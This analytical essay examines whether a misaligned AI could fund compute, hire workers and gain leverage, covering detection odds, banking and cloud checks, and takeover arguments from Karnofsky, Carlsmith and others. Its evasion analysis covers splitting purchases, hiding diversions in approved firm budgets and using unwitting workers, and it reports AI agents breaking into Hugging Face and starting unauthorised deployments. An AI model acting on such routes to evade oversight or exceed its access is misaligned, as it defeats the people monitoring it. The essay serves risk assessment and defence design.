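The AI with $1 million a year could afford about 20 full-time workers, and the one with $100 million about 2,000. If each worker had a 2% chance of reporting their employer, the chance of at least one report would be 33% with 20 workers and nearly 100% with 2,000. If each worker's chance were 0.1%, these figures would fall to 2% and 86%. The 2% and 0.1% are only illustrative. Real workers also talk to each other, so one person's suspicion can spread.

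A worker who thinks he has an ordinary job has little reason to report his employer. Even if he complains that his boss never appears on video, the boss may sound like a normal remote employer. Someone would still have to work out that the employer was an AI and then act.

Workers who know they are breaking the law have the same reason as a dishonest nominee to cooperate with the police once they are caught, but not all do. Knoot made false statements and destroyed evidence after the FBI searched his home. He was protecting himself, but his actions would also have helped his employers for a while.

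A government can also offer more money than the employer. The US State Department has offered rewards of up to $5 million for information that helps disrupt North Korea's illegal finances. That is over 50 times what Prince earned in four years. An AI with $1 million a year couldn't match such an offer.

A worker or a repair company can stop answering without any reward or investigation. For common work, the AI can usually find a replacement, but it may lose a lot of time if the worker is the only person who understands how the equipment fits together. Keeping several people trained for the same job would reduce this risk but raise the wage bill.

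### How pay changes with time, skill and danger

The longer a job lasts, the more workers learn about their employer. Someone who spends an hour moving a box sees one address, but someone who looks after equipment for a year may know the suppliers and have noticed that the owner never calls. The AI could pay that worker well to stay, but it would then depend more on a person who could reveal more about it.

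Skilled workers are usually harder to replace and have better alternatives. They may also ask more questions, since an electrician needs to know what a circuit is for. Someone with a professional licence could lose it by taking part in something illegal, so the employer would have to offer enough to cover this risk, and the worker might still refuse.

The pay offered for illegal work sometimes rises with the seriousness of the crime. ICCT describes Russian-backed channels that offered £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques and £2,500 for burning a British police vehicle. It isn't clear how many people received these advertised amounts.

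But many people accept far less money than the risk seems to warrant. Knoot earned $15,100. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay $15,100 to the companies and forfeit another $15,100. At the $50,000 annual wage assumed earlier, he also lost about $75,000 in earnings while in prison. On these figures, his decision made financial sense only if his chance of getting caught was below about 14%, even ignoring the harm of a criminal record. Phagnasay received at least $3,450 and had to forfeit nearly 200 times as much.

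Such workers may not have known the likely punishment, or may have needed money immediately. The FBI says the North Koreans target people under financial stress, and ICCT found that many saboteurs were in debt or out of work. A misaligned AI might therefore pay less for illegal help than the risk to the workers would suggest. That help could still be unreliable, since workers who underestimated the danger may change their minds once they understand it.

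### Unwitting, indifferent and committed workers

How much a worker knows affects what he will do and for how long.

| Type of worker | What he believes | What he can do | When the AI is likely to lose him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | The job and the employer are ordinary | Lawful work that makes sense to him, such as deliveries, repairs or bookkeeping | When the work or the employer stops looking ordinary |
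| Indifferent | Something is wrong, but the pay is worth it | Some dishonest or illegal work as well | When the danger grows or someone offers more |
| Committed | The work serves a cause he shares | Some long or dangerous work as well | When he no longer thinks it serves the cause |

Unwitting workers are probably the most useful to an AI that wants computing power, since nearly all the work of installing and running a server is legal. A skilled engineer can work for years without knowing who really controls the company, and remote employees often never meet their boss. Luna, the AI shop manager, needed only ordinary retail work from its staff. If an AI had no lawful owner, a real company or person would still have to employ these workers and handle their taxes.

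An AI inside a firm can use unwitting workers even more easily. A technician who receives an order to install a server through the usual system will probably carry it out, because that is his job. But he can also mention the order to his manager over lunch, so the AI may get the server installed without being able to keep it secret.

People can know what a job involves without knowing who the employer is. Some saboteurs didn't know they were working for Russia, but a person who sets fire to a building knows it is a crime. These saboteurs belong with the indifferent workers, as do the Americans who lent their identities to people they knew were abroad. These cases show that some people will commit crimes without knowing who employs them, so an AI might not have to reveal what it was.

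Indifferent workers can do things that unwitting ones would refuse, such as lying to a company about who is using a laptop. They are less suited to protecting something valuable for long, because they stay only for the pay. If police offer leniency or a rival offers more money, the AI may have no other way to keep them loyal.

Workers committed to the employer's cause are rarer. ICCT identified a clear pro-Kremlin position in 26 of the 172 saboteurs, or 15%. Most of these were still willing to take payment, and they were often paid more than the others because they would carry out more sophisticated attacks. They included Earl's group, which ICCT says approached Russian intelligence on its own initiative. Earl reportedly did not wait for approval, which shows that a committed worker may not follow instructions.

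An AI could try to attract committed workers by claiming to serve a political or religious cause, much as Russian recruiters have posed as right-wing extremists. These workers would be loyal to the cause, and they might leave or turn against the AI if they learned who had hired them. Some people might also choose to help a misaligned AI knowingly, but Russia's recruits are weak evidence of how many would, because Russia already had supporters and could train people on its own territory. The three men who blew up a Polish railway line in November 2025 could go straight back to Belarus, whereas an AI would have no country to send its workers to.

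## Could the spending grow without anyone stepping in?

Most people who deal with a hidden buyer check very little. But an AI that keeps buying things has to deal with such people repeatedly, so even a small chance of being questioned each time can add up.

The arithmetic is the same as for workers who might report their employer. If someone questions each purchase with probability q, independently of the other purchases, the chance that nobody questions any of n purchases is:

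(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.5%, this chance is about 37% for 200 purchases and 0.7% for 1,000. By the 139th purchase, someone is more likely than not to have asked a question. The 0.5% is only an example. Nobody seems to have measured the real figure, and it would differ between a cloud rental and a lease.

Someone may also question a purchase without stepping in, because they accept a poor answer or never work out who the buyer is. Suppose only one question in 20 leads somebody to understand the purchase and act on it. The chance that an AI makes 1,000 purchases without anyone stepping in is then 78%. If one question in five led to action, the chance would fall to 37%. Asking four times as many questions would have the same effect if the same share led to action, but a company with a long queue of unread alerts may gain little from producing more.

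### When one check affects the next

The formula treats each purchase as independent. In practice, many purchases share a buyer, an explanation and a reviewer, so the true chance can be much higher or much lower.

Suppose a buyer's explanation is equally likely to be so ordinary that nobody ever questions it, or weak enough that each purchase has a 1% chance of raising a question. The average chance per purchase is still 0.5%, but the chance of completing 1,000 purchases without a question is about 50%, because a buyer with the ordinary explanation always gets through. It would be only 0.7% if each purchase had an independent 0.5% chance of raising a question. Two checks also provide much less protection than the formula suggests if the same people can prepare for both. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants tried to deceive both the company's auditors and the government's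 inspectors.

Repeated purchases can also make a buyer look more unusual. A landlord may ignore one delivery of servers but wonder about the tenth. If each of 200 purchases has a 0.5% chance of prompting a question, there is a 37% chance that nobody asks. If the chance of a question instead rises steadily from 0.5% for the first purchase to 1.5% for the last, the chance that nobody asks drops to 13%.

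Discovering one incident can lead people to others they had missed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then reviewed its agents' other activity. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. A hidden buyer would face a similar risk, since an investigator who understands one purchase can ask the bank for records of all the others.

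### Many small purchases or a few large ones

So far, q has been the same for every purchase, but sellers usually check large orders more closely. The table shows how this affects an AI that spends $1 million in a year. Each figure is the chance that nobody questions any of its purchases, calculated from made-up detection rates.

| Type of check | 10 purchases of $100,000 | 100 purchases of $10,000 | 1,000 purchases of $1,000 |
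|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% chance of a question on every purchase | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 20% chance on each purchase of $50,000 or more, and none below | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% chance each time the buyer's total spending passes another $100,000 | 11% | 11% | 11% |

A fixed check on every purchase penalises a buyer who makes many small purchases, while a check that starts at a threshold penalises only large ones. Using both still leaves the middle column at 61%. Only a check on the buyer's total spending works equally well no matter how the buyer divides the money.

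Banks have dealt with this problem for decades. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must add together transactions made on the same day if they know that one person is behind them. Splitting up a deposit to avoid the report is itself a crime.

Purchases can be added up only if somebody recognises that they belong together. A cloud company can compare the owners and payment details of its own accounts. The November 2026 rule on remote access counts some linked data centres together, but unrelated sellers would have to share information to connect their sales, as Egan and Heim recommend.

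A shared record of who rents how much compute would reduce customers' privacy. It would reveal which companies were about to train a model or expand, information their competitors would want, and a single leak could expose every customer. A government could also use the record to watch researchers or journalists who had done nothing wrong.

Matching customers could also take considerable work. Suppose 50 rental companies have 2,000 customers each. Those 100,000 customers form about 5 billion pairs to compare. If the matching software wrongly links one pair in a million, it produces about 5,000 false matches. Checking them at half an hour each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's work, and some honest customers would wait for their servers in the meantime.

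Sellers could reduce these drawbacks by sharing records only for customers above a certain size, or by using cryptographic methods that let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. These methods need an identifier that is the same at both companies, so the companies would still need an identity check. A high size threshold would protect most customers' privacy but miss smaller buyers, such as the AI with $1 million a year.

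### Buying openly for a firm

An AI that buys things for a firm may not have to hide its purchases. Suppose it manages a software company's cloud account and recommends renting 10% more servers every quarter. Business is growing, so the managers approve each increase. After three years, the company rents more than three times as many servers as at the start, and every order is in the accounts with its approval. The AI could get some of those servers for its own purposes without falsifying any records.

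Someone would have to ask whether the company needed the servers, and many companies have struggled to answer that question about their own employees' use of AI. TVOvermind's *A Major Company Just Accidentally Spent $500 Million On AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that an unnamed company ran up a $500 million bill for Anthropic's Claude in one month because it had set no usage limits. The figure is hard to verify without the company's name. If it is right, the company spent five times as much in one month as the richest of the three AIs earns in a year.

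The same article describes two cases at named companies. Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget by April. At Amazon, a leaderboard ranked employees by their use of AI on an internal software platform, and some began giving agents needless tasks to raise their rank. Amazon closed the leaderboard, but until then a misaligned AI's extra computing could easily have passed, like those needless tasks, for enthusiasm about the company's tools.

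A small diversion is also easy to miss in a large budget. If a firm spends $100 million a year on computing and its bill normally varies by 5% from month to month, a 1% loss won't stand out in the total. That loss would come to $1 million a year, as much as the middle AI's whole income.

No published study seems to measure how often people reviewing an AI agent's orders catch an unjustified purchase. The nearest evidence comes from accidents. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report, in which a financial company used an agent to correct errors in its ledger. The agent reached a corrupted entry and kept retrying, making more than 15,000 paid requests to online services in under an hour and costing the company about $50,000 before anyone noticed.

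That is over four requests a second, too fast for a human to have approved each one. The agent was also disrupting live business transactions, which may have helped people notice. An AI that rented a few more servers each month would spend far more slowly and disrupt nothing.

Even if an AI places orders slowly enough for people to review each one, they may start approving them out of habit. If a manager reviews 100 orders a day and one in 1,000 is unjustified, the manager will see an unjustified order once every ten days on average. Research on automation in fields such as aviation has found that people monitor a system less carefully when it is usually right, and an AI buyer with a good record would create the same conditions.

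Responsibility for checking may also fall between departments. A researcher at the security company Forcepoint, quoted in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high*, says security teams "rarely watch cloud billing dashboards" and finance teams rarely examine how agents work. Forcepoint sells security products, so it benefits from this worry. But PYMNTS's *The CFO’s Guide to LLMjacking* describes a similar gap between technical access to a service and financial authorisation to spend on it. The department that sees the bill may not see what the agent did, much as the seller and the landlord each saw half of the Supermicro front's activities.

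Better records help only if someone disputes a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each participant saw, but according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), that record doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. If a manager did approve the purchase, there may be no dispute.

Forcepoint recommends automatic cut-offs and separate budgets for each user, team and access key. Churchill also wants a limit that stops the agent and calls a human. Such limits work better against accidents than against gradual growth, because managers normally raise a budget when the business seems to need it. To catch gradual growth, the firm would have to state what each server was for and later check that it was used that way, preferably through someone who doesn't rely on what the AI reports.

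AI companies run more agents with access to computing power than almost anyone else. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside four of these companies plausibly could have started small unauthorised deployments, though not highly robust ones.

### Is paying for compute easy to stop?

Researchers disagree about how well society could stop an AI outside any firm from paying for compute. In an exchange on the AI Alignment Forum, Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that people were paying too little attention to AIs that copy themselves and adapt without human help. He thought it was important whether an AI could steadily earn enough to pay for the GPU it ran on, which he priced at $1 an hour for illustration. If it could, its copies might multiply until they reached some limit and then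 be as hard to eliminate as an endemic virus.

Richard Ngo was sceptical because he thought an AI living this way would be at the edges of society, fighting off attempts to find it, with far less compute than the leading developers. One suggestion was that it could make up for this with huge amounts of skilled labour, but Ngo replied in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies* that more labour would make the AI easier to detect and shut down. He thought it would be hard to prevent the AI from earning criminal income, but "relatively easy to stop" it from paying for compute.

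Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR, wrote in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies* that shutting down every rogue AI operation might be quite tough. He argued that many GPUs around the world were untracked, that sellers often asked buyers very little, and that small sites would need little power. He compared the problem to eliminating insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have found hard to do completely even with great effort.

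Ryan Greenblatt agreed that legitimate compute would be hard to restrict, because that would require controlling the sale and rental of ordinary eight-GPU servers. Another participant reported renting three of them the week before without any identity check. This was one human's experience in 2024, but the United States still has no general requirement to identify such customers.

Wijk accepted that governments could limit the AIs' scale, deny them most of the GPU supply and weaken their position over time. He also did not claim that the skills needed to survive would be enough to take over or cause great damage. Ngo mainly doubted that such AIs could become large enough to matter.

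Both could be right. Suppose there are 20 operations, and the authorities have a 90% chance of closing each one within a year, independently of the others. They would close 18 on average, which most people would call a success, but they would have only a 12% chance of closing all 20. That chance would be higher if the operations shared weaknesses.

Going by Greenblatt's numbers, the cost of servers could also limit growth, even without customer checks. He guessed that an advanced model might take up 5 terabytes even after compression, so running a single copy would need eight to twelve of these servers. At the $17,200 a month per server assumed earlier, that costs about $1.7 million to $2.5 million a year. The AI with $1 million a year could not keep one such copy running all the time, while an AI with $100 million a year could run about 40 to 60. A smaller model would cost less to run but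 might be less capable.

The two also disagreed about what would happen if governments decided to slow AI development. Ngo thought a world able to coordinate on a large slowdown could also restrict rogue AIs severely. Greenblatt agreed that this would reduce the risk but thought removing rogue AIs completely might be harder than the slowdown itself, because they don't need human employees, whom governments could otherwise use to track a project. He guessed capable AIs at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to succeed.

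Another participant pointed out that companies could run similar AIs under human control. A company might let a profitable AI service rent its own servers and adjust itself to earn more. Competition from such companies would lower the price of AI work or raise the price of compute, leaving an independent AI with little surplus. But there would be no obvious moment to step in, since each extra server would be a normal business decision. This makes the open purchases described above at least as important as the hidden ones Ngo and Wijk discussed.

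Ngo seems right that payment for compute is easy to stop once somebody has identified the buyer, since a cloud company can switch off a server in minutes. Identifying the buyer is difficult, especially when the purchase is only a few servers. Ngo's argument about size is somewhat convincing for an AI with $100 million a year, because it would deal often with salespeople, landlords and engineers. For the smaller AIs, his claim depends on governments introducing identity checks for small rentals and enforcing them in many countries, which they have not done.

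### What happens after a flag?

A flag usually goes to whoever runs the check. At a bank, this is the compliance staff. At a cloud company, it is the abuse team, which often just passes the warning to the account holder. Inside a firm, it may be the finance department or the engineer who set up the agent.

The person who receives a flag will nearly always suspect something more ordinary than a misaligned AI. Suppose one cloud customer in 100,000 is such an AI, and a good check flags it 90% of the time while wrongly flagging 1% of honest customers. Out of 100,000 customers, the check would flag about 1,000 honest ones and at most one AI. A reviewer who treated every flag as a false alarm would be right about 99.9% of the time.

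Fraud can give some idea of how quickly people act once they understand what is happening. Criminals have been stealing companies' access to AI models and using it at the companies' expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports that some victims' bills rose by more than $100,000 in a day. One thief made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. These companies could end the theft by cancelling the stolen access keys, and they had a strong reason to act quickly because they were paying for the use.

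Victims also help banks freeze money quickly. In 2023, an FBI team that asks banks to stop fraudulent transfers acted in about 3,000 cases and had about 71% of the $758 million involved frozen. The team relies on people reporting fraud soon after it happens, because the money may otherwise have been moved elsewhere. When an AI spends income from ordinary work, there is no victim to report it.

The official process is slower when nobody has complained. A US bank generally has 30 days after detecting a suspicious transaction to report it to the Treasury, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It can close the account sooner. In Britain, a bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make a payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal normally blocks the payment for another 31 days, which a court can extend. These powers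 are meant for criminal money, so it isn't clear that a bank could use them against honestly earned income just because an AI controlled it.

During a 30-day delay, the AI with $1 million a year could spend about $82,000, and the one with $100 million a year about $8.2 million. The delay therefore matters much more for the richest AI, and a bank could prevent a lot of spending by freezing its account before investigating. But a bank that froze the account of every customer with an odd payment would leave many honest businesses unable to pay their staff.

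AI companies have been slow to recognise some problems in their own records. OpenAI has conceded, Tom's Guide reports, that warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack could have led it to respond earlier. Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts for similar incidents and found three. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the scan missed a fourth, from January, because it relied on an AI search. Anthropic found the transcripts only in August, while collecting them for METR.

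According to MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, a human at OpenAI now has to clear a severe alert about its more capable models within 30 minutes, or the activity shuts down automatically. Most payments and rentals, by contrast, continue until someone stops them. A firm could adopt a rule like OpenAI's for unusual purchases by its own agents, since wrongly delaying an order would usually do little harm. It would be riskier for a cloud company to switch off a customer's servers automatically, because a hospital might be using them.

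The power to intervene is also divided among cloud companies, banks and police. A cloud company can suspend an account but can't seize the customer's money. A bank can freeze the money but can't shut down the server, which may be paid for until the end of the month. Police can usually seize both with a court's permission, but they need evidence of a crime or another legal ground. If an AI had earned its money honestly and paid its bills, they might have neither until they could show that someone had lied about who controlled the company.

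The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill before the US Congress, would let officials slow or shut down powerful AI models they considered a public threat. Thubron describes the bill, a response to the July attack, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face*. A shutdown could work quickly if the AI ran on its developer's computers, but if a copy ran on servers rented through an ordinary company, officials would first have to find those servers.

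## When does what an AI has bought give it leverage over people?

An AI's purchases give it leverage when they let it make people do or accept something because refusing would have bad consequences. For example, officials who have found an AI's servers can usually get them switched off, but they may hesitate if this would hurt somebody else, such as the patients of a hospital whose records are on the same machines. Most purchases don't provide leverage. Someone who owns a warehouse full of GPUs can run many programs, but this doesn't oblige anyone else to do what he wants.

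### Four tests

A purchase gives an AI leverage over people who know about it and want to stop it only if four things are true:

1. Other people depend on what the AI bought, or the AI could harm them with it.
2. Nobody can quickly seize it or switch it off.
3. People believe that the AI would carry out a threat to use it or withhold it.
4. The humans who operate it go on obeying during an open conflict.

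Dependence is easy to overestimate. The political scientist David Baldwin points out in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that a country doesn't come to depend on a foreign seller by importing sand or caviar, because it can easily buy sand elsewhere and do without caviar. He measures dependence by how much a country would lose by giving up the trade, as the economist Albert Hirschman had done in 1945.

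Suppose an AI controls a small company that makes a valve needed by 40 factories. Each factory loses $50,000 a day without it, so together they lose d = $2 million a day, and finding another supplier takes t = 20 days. If p is the chance, in the factories' view, that the AI would really stop deliveries, they have a financial reason to accept a demand costing them D only if:

D < p × d × t

If the factories put the chance that the company would stop deliveries at 10%, they would give up at most $4 million. They may well put the chance low, because the company would lose sales by stopping. If a court could install a new manager and restart deliveries within three days, the figure would fall to $600,000. The threat would also give the factories a reason to find a second supplier, so the AI might not be able to repeat it.

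The table applies the four tests to five things an AI might have paid for.

| What the AI has | Do others depend on it, or could it harm them? | Is it safe from quick seizure or shutdown? | Would people believe a threat? | Would its operators obey in open conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers | Only if they run a service that people need | No, the cloud company can cut them off in minutes | Rarely, since the AI needs them more than anyone else does | No, the operators work for the cloud company |
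| Owned servers | Only if they run a service that people need | Partly, because police have to find them and usually need a court's permission | Rarely, for the same reason | Doubtful, because a nominee or technician has the keys |
| A supplier of something scarce | Yes, until customers find a substitute | Partly, because a court or government can install new managers | Yes, if the AI can afford to lose the sales | Uncertain, because staff may work for whoever pays them next |
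| A workforce | The workers need their wages, and a town may need the jobs | Partly, because a bank can freeze the payroll | Yes for dismissals, less so for anything illegal | Mostly not, unless they share the AI's cause |
| A stake in critical infrastructure | Yes, often thousands of people | No, because regulators and courts can usually step in | Rarely for a small stake, which gives no control over operations | Unlikely, because engineers would know whom they were harming |

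None of the five clearly passes all the tests. The scarce supplier comes closest, but its leverage lasts only while its customers lack an alternative. More people depend on infrastructure than on any of the others, but this also gives officials the most reason to intervene.

A large employer can have leverage without threatening anyone. If a company employs 2,000 people in a town of 10,000, the council will probably listen when it asks for a new road. An AI with $100 million a year could pay that many workers, and if a real company employed them, the influence this gave over the council would be ordinary and lawful. But the council would be trying to keep the jobs, so it might be just as happy if the company had a new owner.

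### Why money buys goods more easily than obedience

Countries with great resources often fail to get their way, as the United States did in Vietnam. Baldwin thinks the likely mistake is that analysts counted tanks and bombs without asking who was trying to get whom to do what. He compares the loser to someone with a great bridge hand who is playing poker. He finds this more likely than the common explanation that the countries' leaders lacked skill or determination.

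A resource that helps with one purpose can be useless or harmful for another. Nuclear weapons can deter an attack, but a candidate for mayor who threatened voters with them would lose. Similarly, an AI can use its servers to earn money and run more copies of itself, but in a dispute with the police, the police can confiscate the servers and use them as evidence.

Baldwin argues in *Money and Power* (1971) that even purchasing power is a relation between people, in which a buyer gets a seller to sell. Robinson Crusoe had no purchasing power until Friday arrived. Money usually gives its holder this power because it can buy almost anything, but it works only with sellers who accept it and only for things they will sell. Baldwin's examples of things money can't ordinarily buy include atomic bombs and certain kinds of friendship.

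He expects money to be among the more widely useful resources in politics, along with time, information and a reputation for keeping promises and carrying out threats. But politics has no currency that works as money does in a market. The owner of an oil field can easily exchange it for a factory, while a country that can deter a nuclear attack cannot exchange that ability for the leadership of poorer countries.

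The first four steps of conversion, from receiving money to controlling what it buys, mostly require purchasing power. The fifth requires people who object to the AI's control to put up with it, and no seller can promise that on their behalf.

Baldwin recommends assuming that a resource works only in its own setting until there is evidence that it works elsewhere. He was writing about states, though, and rich companies have sometimes turned money into political influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. But it was a lawful industry with open lobbyists, millions of customers and many employees, and governments still eventually restricted it. An AI with no lawful owner would have to build similar support while hiding who was paying for it.

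### What oil money does for a ruler

The theory of the rentier state suggests how an AI could come to need fewer people. A rentier state gets much of its income from abroad, usually by selling oil, instead of taxing its own population. Only a few people produce this income, and the government mostly decides how to share it out. A ruler who doesn't need taxes has less reason to bargain with taxpayers, and scholars argue that people who aren't taxed are therefore less likely to get political representation.

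In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested part of this theory on data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that relied on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East and after he allowed for other differences. He found a similar pattern for other mineral exports. Researchers still disagree about whether oil is the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for growing oil wealth to make them more authoritarian.

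An AI's income would resemble oil revenue in some ways. It could come from customers anywhere in the world, and earning it would require few human workers. An AI that relied on such income wouldn't have to please taxpayers, shareholders or voters.

However, the ruler in this theory is independent only of taxpayers. He still needs soldiers, officials and suppliers who accept his money and stay loyal when someone challenges him. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that rentier states use their wealth to keep the loyalty of groups such as the military, and that even totalitarian states need human security staff, who can refuse orders.

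The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue and one of the largest armies in the region, but both depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. In the autumn of 1978 the oil workers went on strike and exports collapsed. The following February the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the government fell the same day.

The Shah also started with advantages that an AI would lack. His soldiers had legal authority to arrest people, the oil was on territory he controlled, and other governments recognised him. Rentier theory explains how an existing ruler can stay in power, so it gives little reason to think an outsider could buy that power. An AI would have little except pay to keep its hired workers loyal.

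Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could weaken this dependence on human loyalty by automating police and military work. A machine would not refuse an order out of sympathy for protesters. But a government would normally own those machines, and a misaligned AI would gain from them only if it could direct them. Buying servers or paying staff would not give it that control.

### Economic routes to a takeover

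Three well-known arguments that AI could overpower humanity include money, but each relies on purchases at a different point.

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* summarises an argument from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In this argument, an AI far more capable than any human could quickly earn vast wealth for itself or for human allies, out-plan and manipulate people, and develop new technology. Purchases matter mainly while the AI still needs influence, services and hardware that it can't produce itself. Its decisive advantage comes later, from technology that nobody else has. Anyone who doubts that an AI could develop such technology has little reason to think that its money would be decisive.

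Karnofsky argues that AIs no cleverer than humans could win by weight of numbers. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computers used for training could then provide:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

The company that trained the AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. Companies would create the copies for profit, so nobody would have to buy anything secretly.

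Purchases matter when these AIs want somewhere humans can't shut down. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies rent servers and acquire property for an "AI headquarters". Humans would officially own it, so the authorities might struggle to recognise the danger. The headquarters would earn money and expand until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

An AI would be vulnerable until people hesitated to act against it. Police could enter its new headquarters like any other building, and the allies who owned it could lock the AI out or freeze its assets. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to avoid shutdown, but he calls the details speculative. His scenario also includes AIs that threaten key people or already operate military equipment. Either could provide leverage that doesn't come from buying property.

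The number of AIs also matters a lot. On Karnofsky's assumptions, the 3,870 H100s that $100 million a year can rent would run about 38,000 AIs if the chips always worked at full speed, or about one for every 8,000 in his starting population. (The earlier estimate of 480 copies was for current large models, each using a whole server.) An AI that relied on its own purchases would therefore be much weaker than the one he describes, unless AIs that companies were already running joined in.

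Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is more cautious about each route. It lists money, compute and hired labour among many possible sources of power, and gives reasons an AI might fail to get enough of them. For example, compute may be in high demand, and to make its own chips, an AI would need a factory costing billions of dollars. Large factories and laboratories are also hard to hide. Purchases come fairly early in this account, as one way to get chips and workers. Carlsmith stresses that seeking power is a long way from getting and keeping it.

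He also describes a more peaceful route, in which an AI gains power largely by selling valuable goods and services. It might behave well for years because open misconduct wasn't yet worth the risk of being caught. He thinks humans would be in a weak position if many such systems came to drive most of the world's scientific and economic growth, even if no single AI dominated.

This route fits the first test best, because customers would have come to depend on the AIs willingly. It could also begin with an ordinary firm's approved purchases, which managers have little reason to question. But the AIs would need far more than $100 million a year to become indispensable to a whole economy.

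### Who protects the property?

Much of what owners can do with their property depends on other people enforcing their rights. A landlord can remove a trespasser because the police will come, and a company can collect a debt because a court will order payment. If a government decides that a buyer is dangerous, it can stop protecting the buyer's rights and use the same courts and police to take the property away. This limit applies to honest purchases too, since a valid title is worth little if the state won't enforce it.

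Governments can sometimes take control of a company from its owner and keep it running, so customers' dependence on the company does not always protect the owner. In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany put Gazprom Germania under the control of the German network regulator. The company belonged to Russia's state gas company and had an important role in storing and supplying gas in Germany. It kept operating under the new management.

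Russia had much more leverage through the gas itself, which came from fields Germany couldn't seize. By September it had stopped pipeline deliveries to Germany, which had relied on Russia for about half of its gas imports the year before. Replacing the gas was extremely expensive, but Germany kept supporting Ukraine. An AI that owned a gas storage site or a power station inside a country would be in the same position as Gazprom Germania's owner, but would not have a state's backing.

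Owners can also lose influence without anyone seizing their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs as the economy changed. Millidge was warning humans who expect their investments to protect them from AI, but the warning applies equally to an AI that assumes the property it buys will stay important.

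Kulveit and colleagues also provide the best reply to the objection. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's work and spending. In the US, wages make up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%. If AI replaced most human work, a growing share of tax revenue would come from AI profits. Governments would then have less reason to look after their citizens and more reason to protect the businesses paying those taxes.

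One of their proposals is to limit AI systems' ability to own assets or take part in markets. They expect these limits to be mostly temporary, because they sacrifice economic value. The more value a rule sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get round it, and a country that keeps the rule may fall behind one that doesn't. A government that wanted to seize property from AI-run companies would face the same pressures. It might have the legal power to do so but decide that the economic loss would be too great.

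Suppose AI-run companies pay 40% of a country's taxes. Closing all of them would leave the government unable to fund its pensions and hospitals without heavy borrowing, but closing one small company would barely reduce tax revenue. General dependence on AI would therefore protect a particular misaligned AI only if officials couldn't tell it apart from the others, or if the others stopped work to support it. Karnofsky assumes that AIs would coordinate in this way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence without such coordination, because companies and governments follow ordinary incentives, even if no AI is trying to take power.

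*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Governments might interrupt that progress while they could still bear the loss, but they would have to give up some of the benefits before the danger was obvious.

For now, the reply would be of little use to the three AIs considered here. The US federal government collects about $5 trillion a year. Even if it took the richest AI's whole $100 million in tax, that would be 0.002% of its revenue, so losing it would make almost no difference.

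### A rich organisation that gained little leverage

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is a useful human comparison because it had money, companies, land and very loyal members, some of whom carried out the gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. According to *25 years after Tokyo subway attack Aum is a shadow*, police valued the group at about ¥430 million in 1989. By 1995 it was worth an estimated ¥100 billion (roughly $1 billion) and had more than 30 branches in six countries. An AI with an income of $100 million a year would need about ten years to save as much.

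Aum asked new members to donate everything they owned, and earned more from yoga lessons, books and computer services. In 1987 it opened a New York office, which looked for advanced equipment, software and computer hardware, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*. It also bought land in several parts of Japan and a remote property in Australia.

People were suspicious of Aum long before the authorities acted. One landowner cancelled a sale after learning who the buyer was. A group of lawyers took its concerns to the police in April 1994, eleven months before the subway attack. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that newspapers were linking Aum to an earlier attack by the winter of 1994–95. Of the four events that make up notice, the first had happened and the second had partly happened, since people had flagged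 the group and partly understood it, but the police had not acted.

Aum was wealthy but still wanted more cash. In February 1995 its members abducted a member's brother to extract money for the group. Much of Aum's estimated ¥100 billion was probably in land and buildings, which are hard to turn into cash quickly.

Police raided Aum's sites two days after the subway attack and arrested its leader in May. In October a Tokyo court ordered Aum dissolved as a religious corporation, which ended its legal privileges, and the group went bankrupt the following year. Aum's property had given officials no reason to hold back, because customers who bought its computers could go to another shop and nobody outside the group needed its land.

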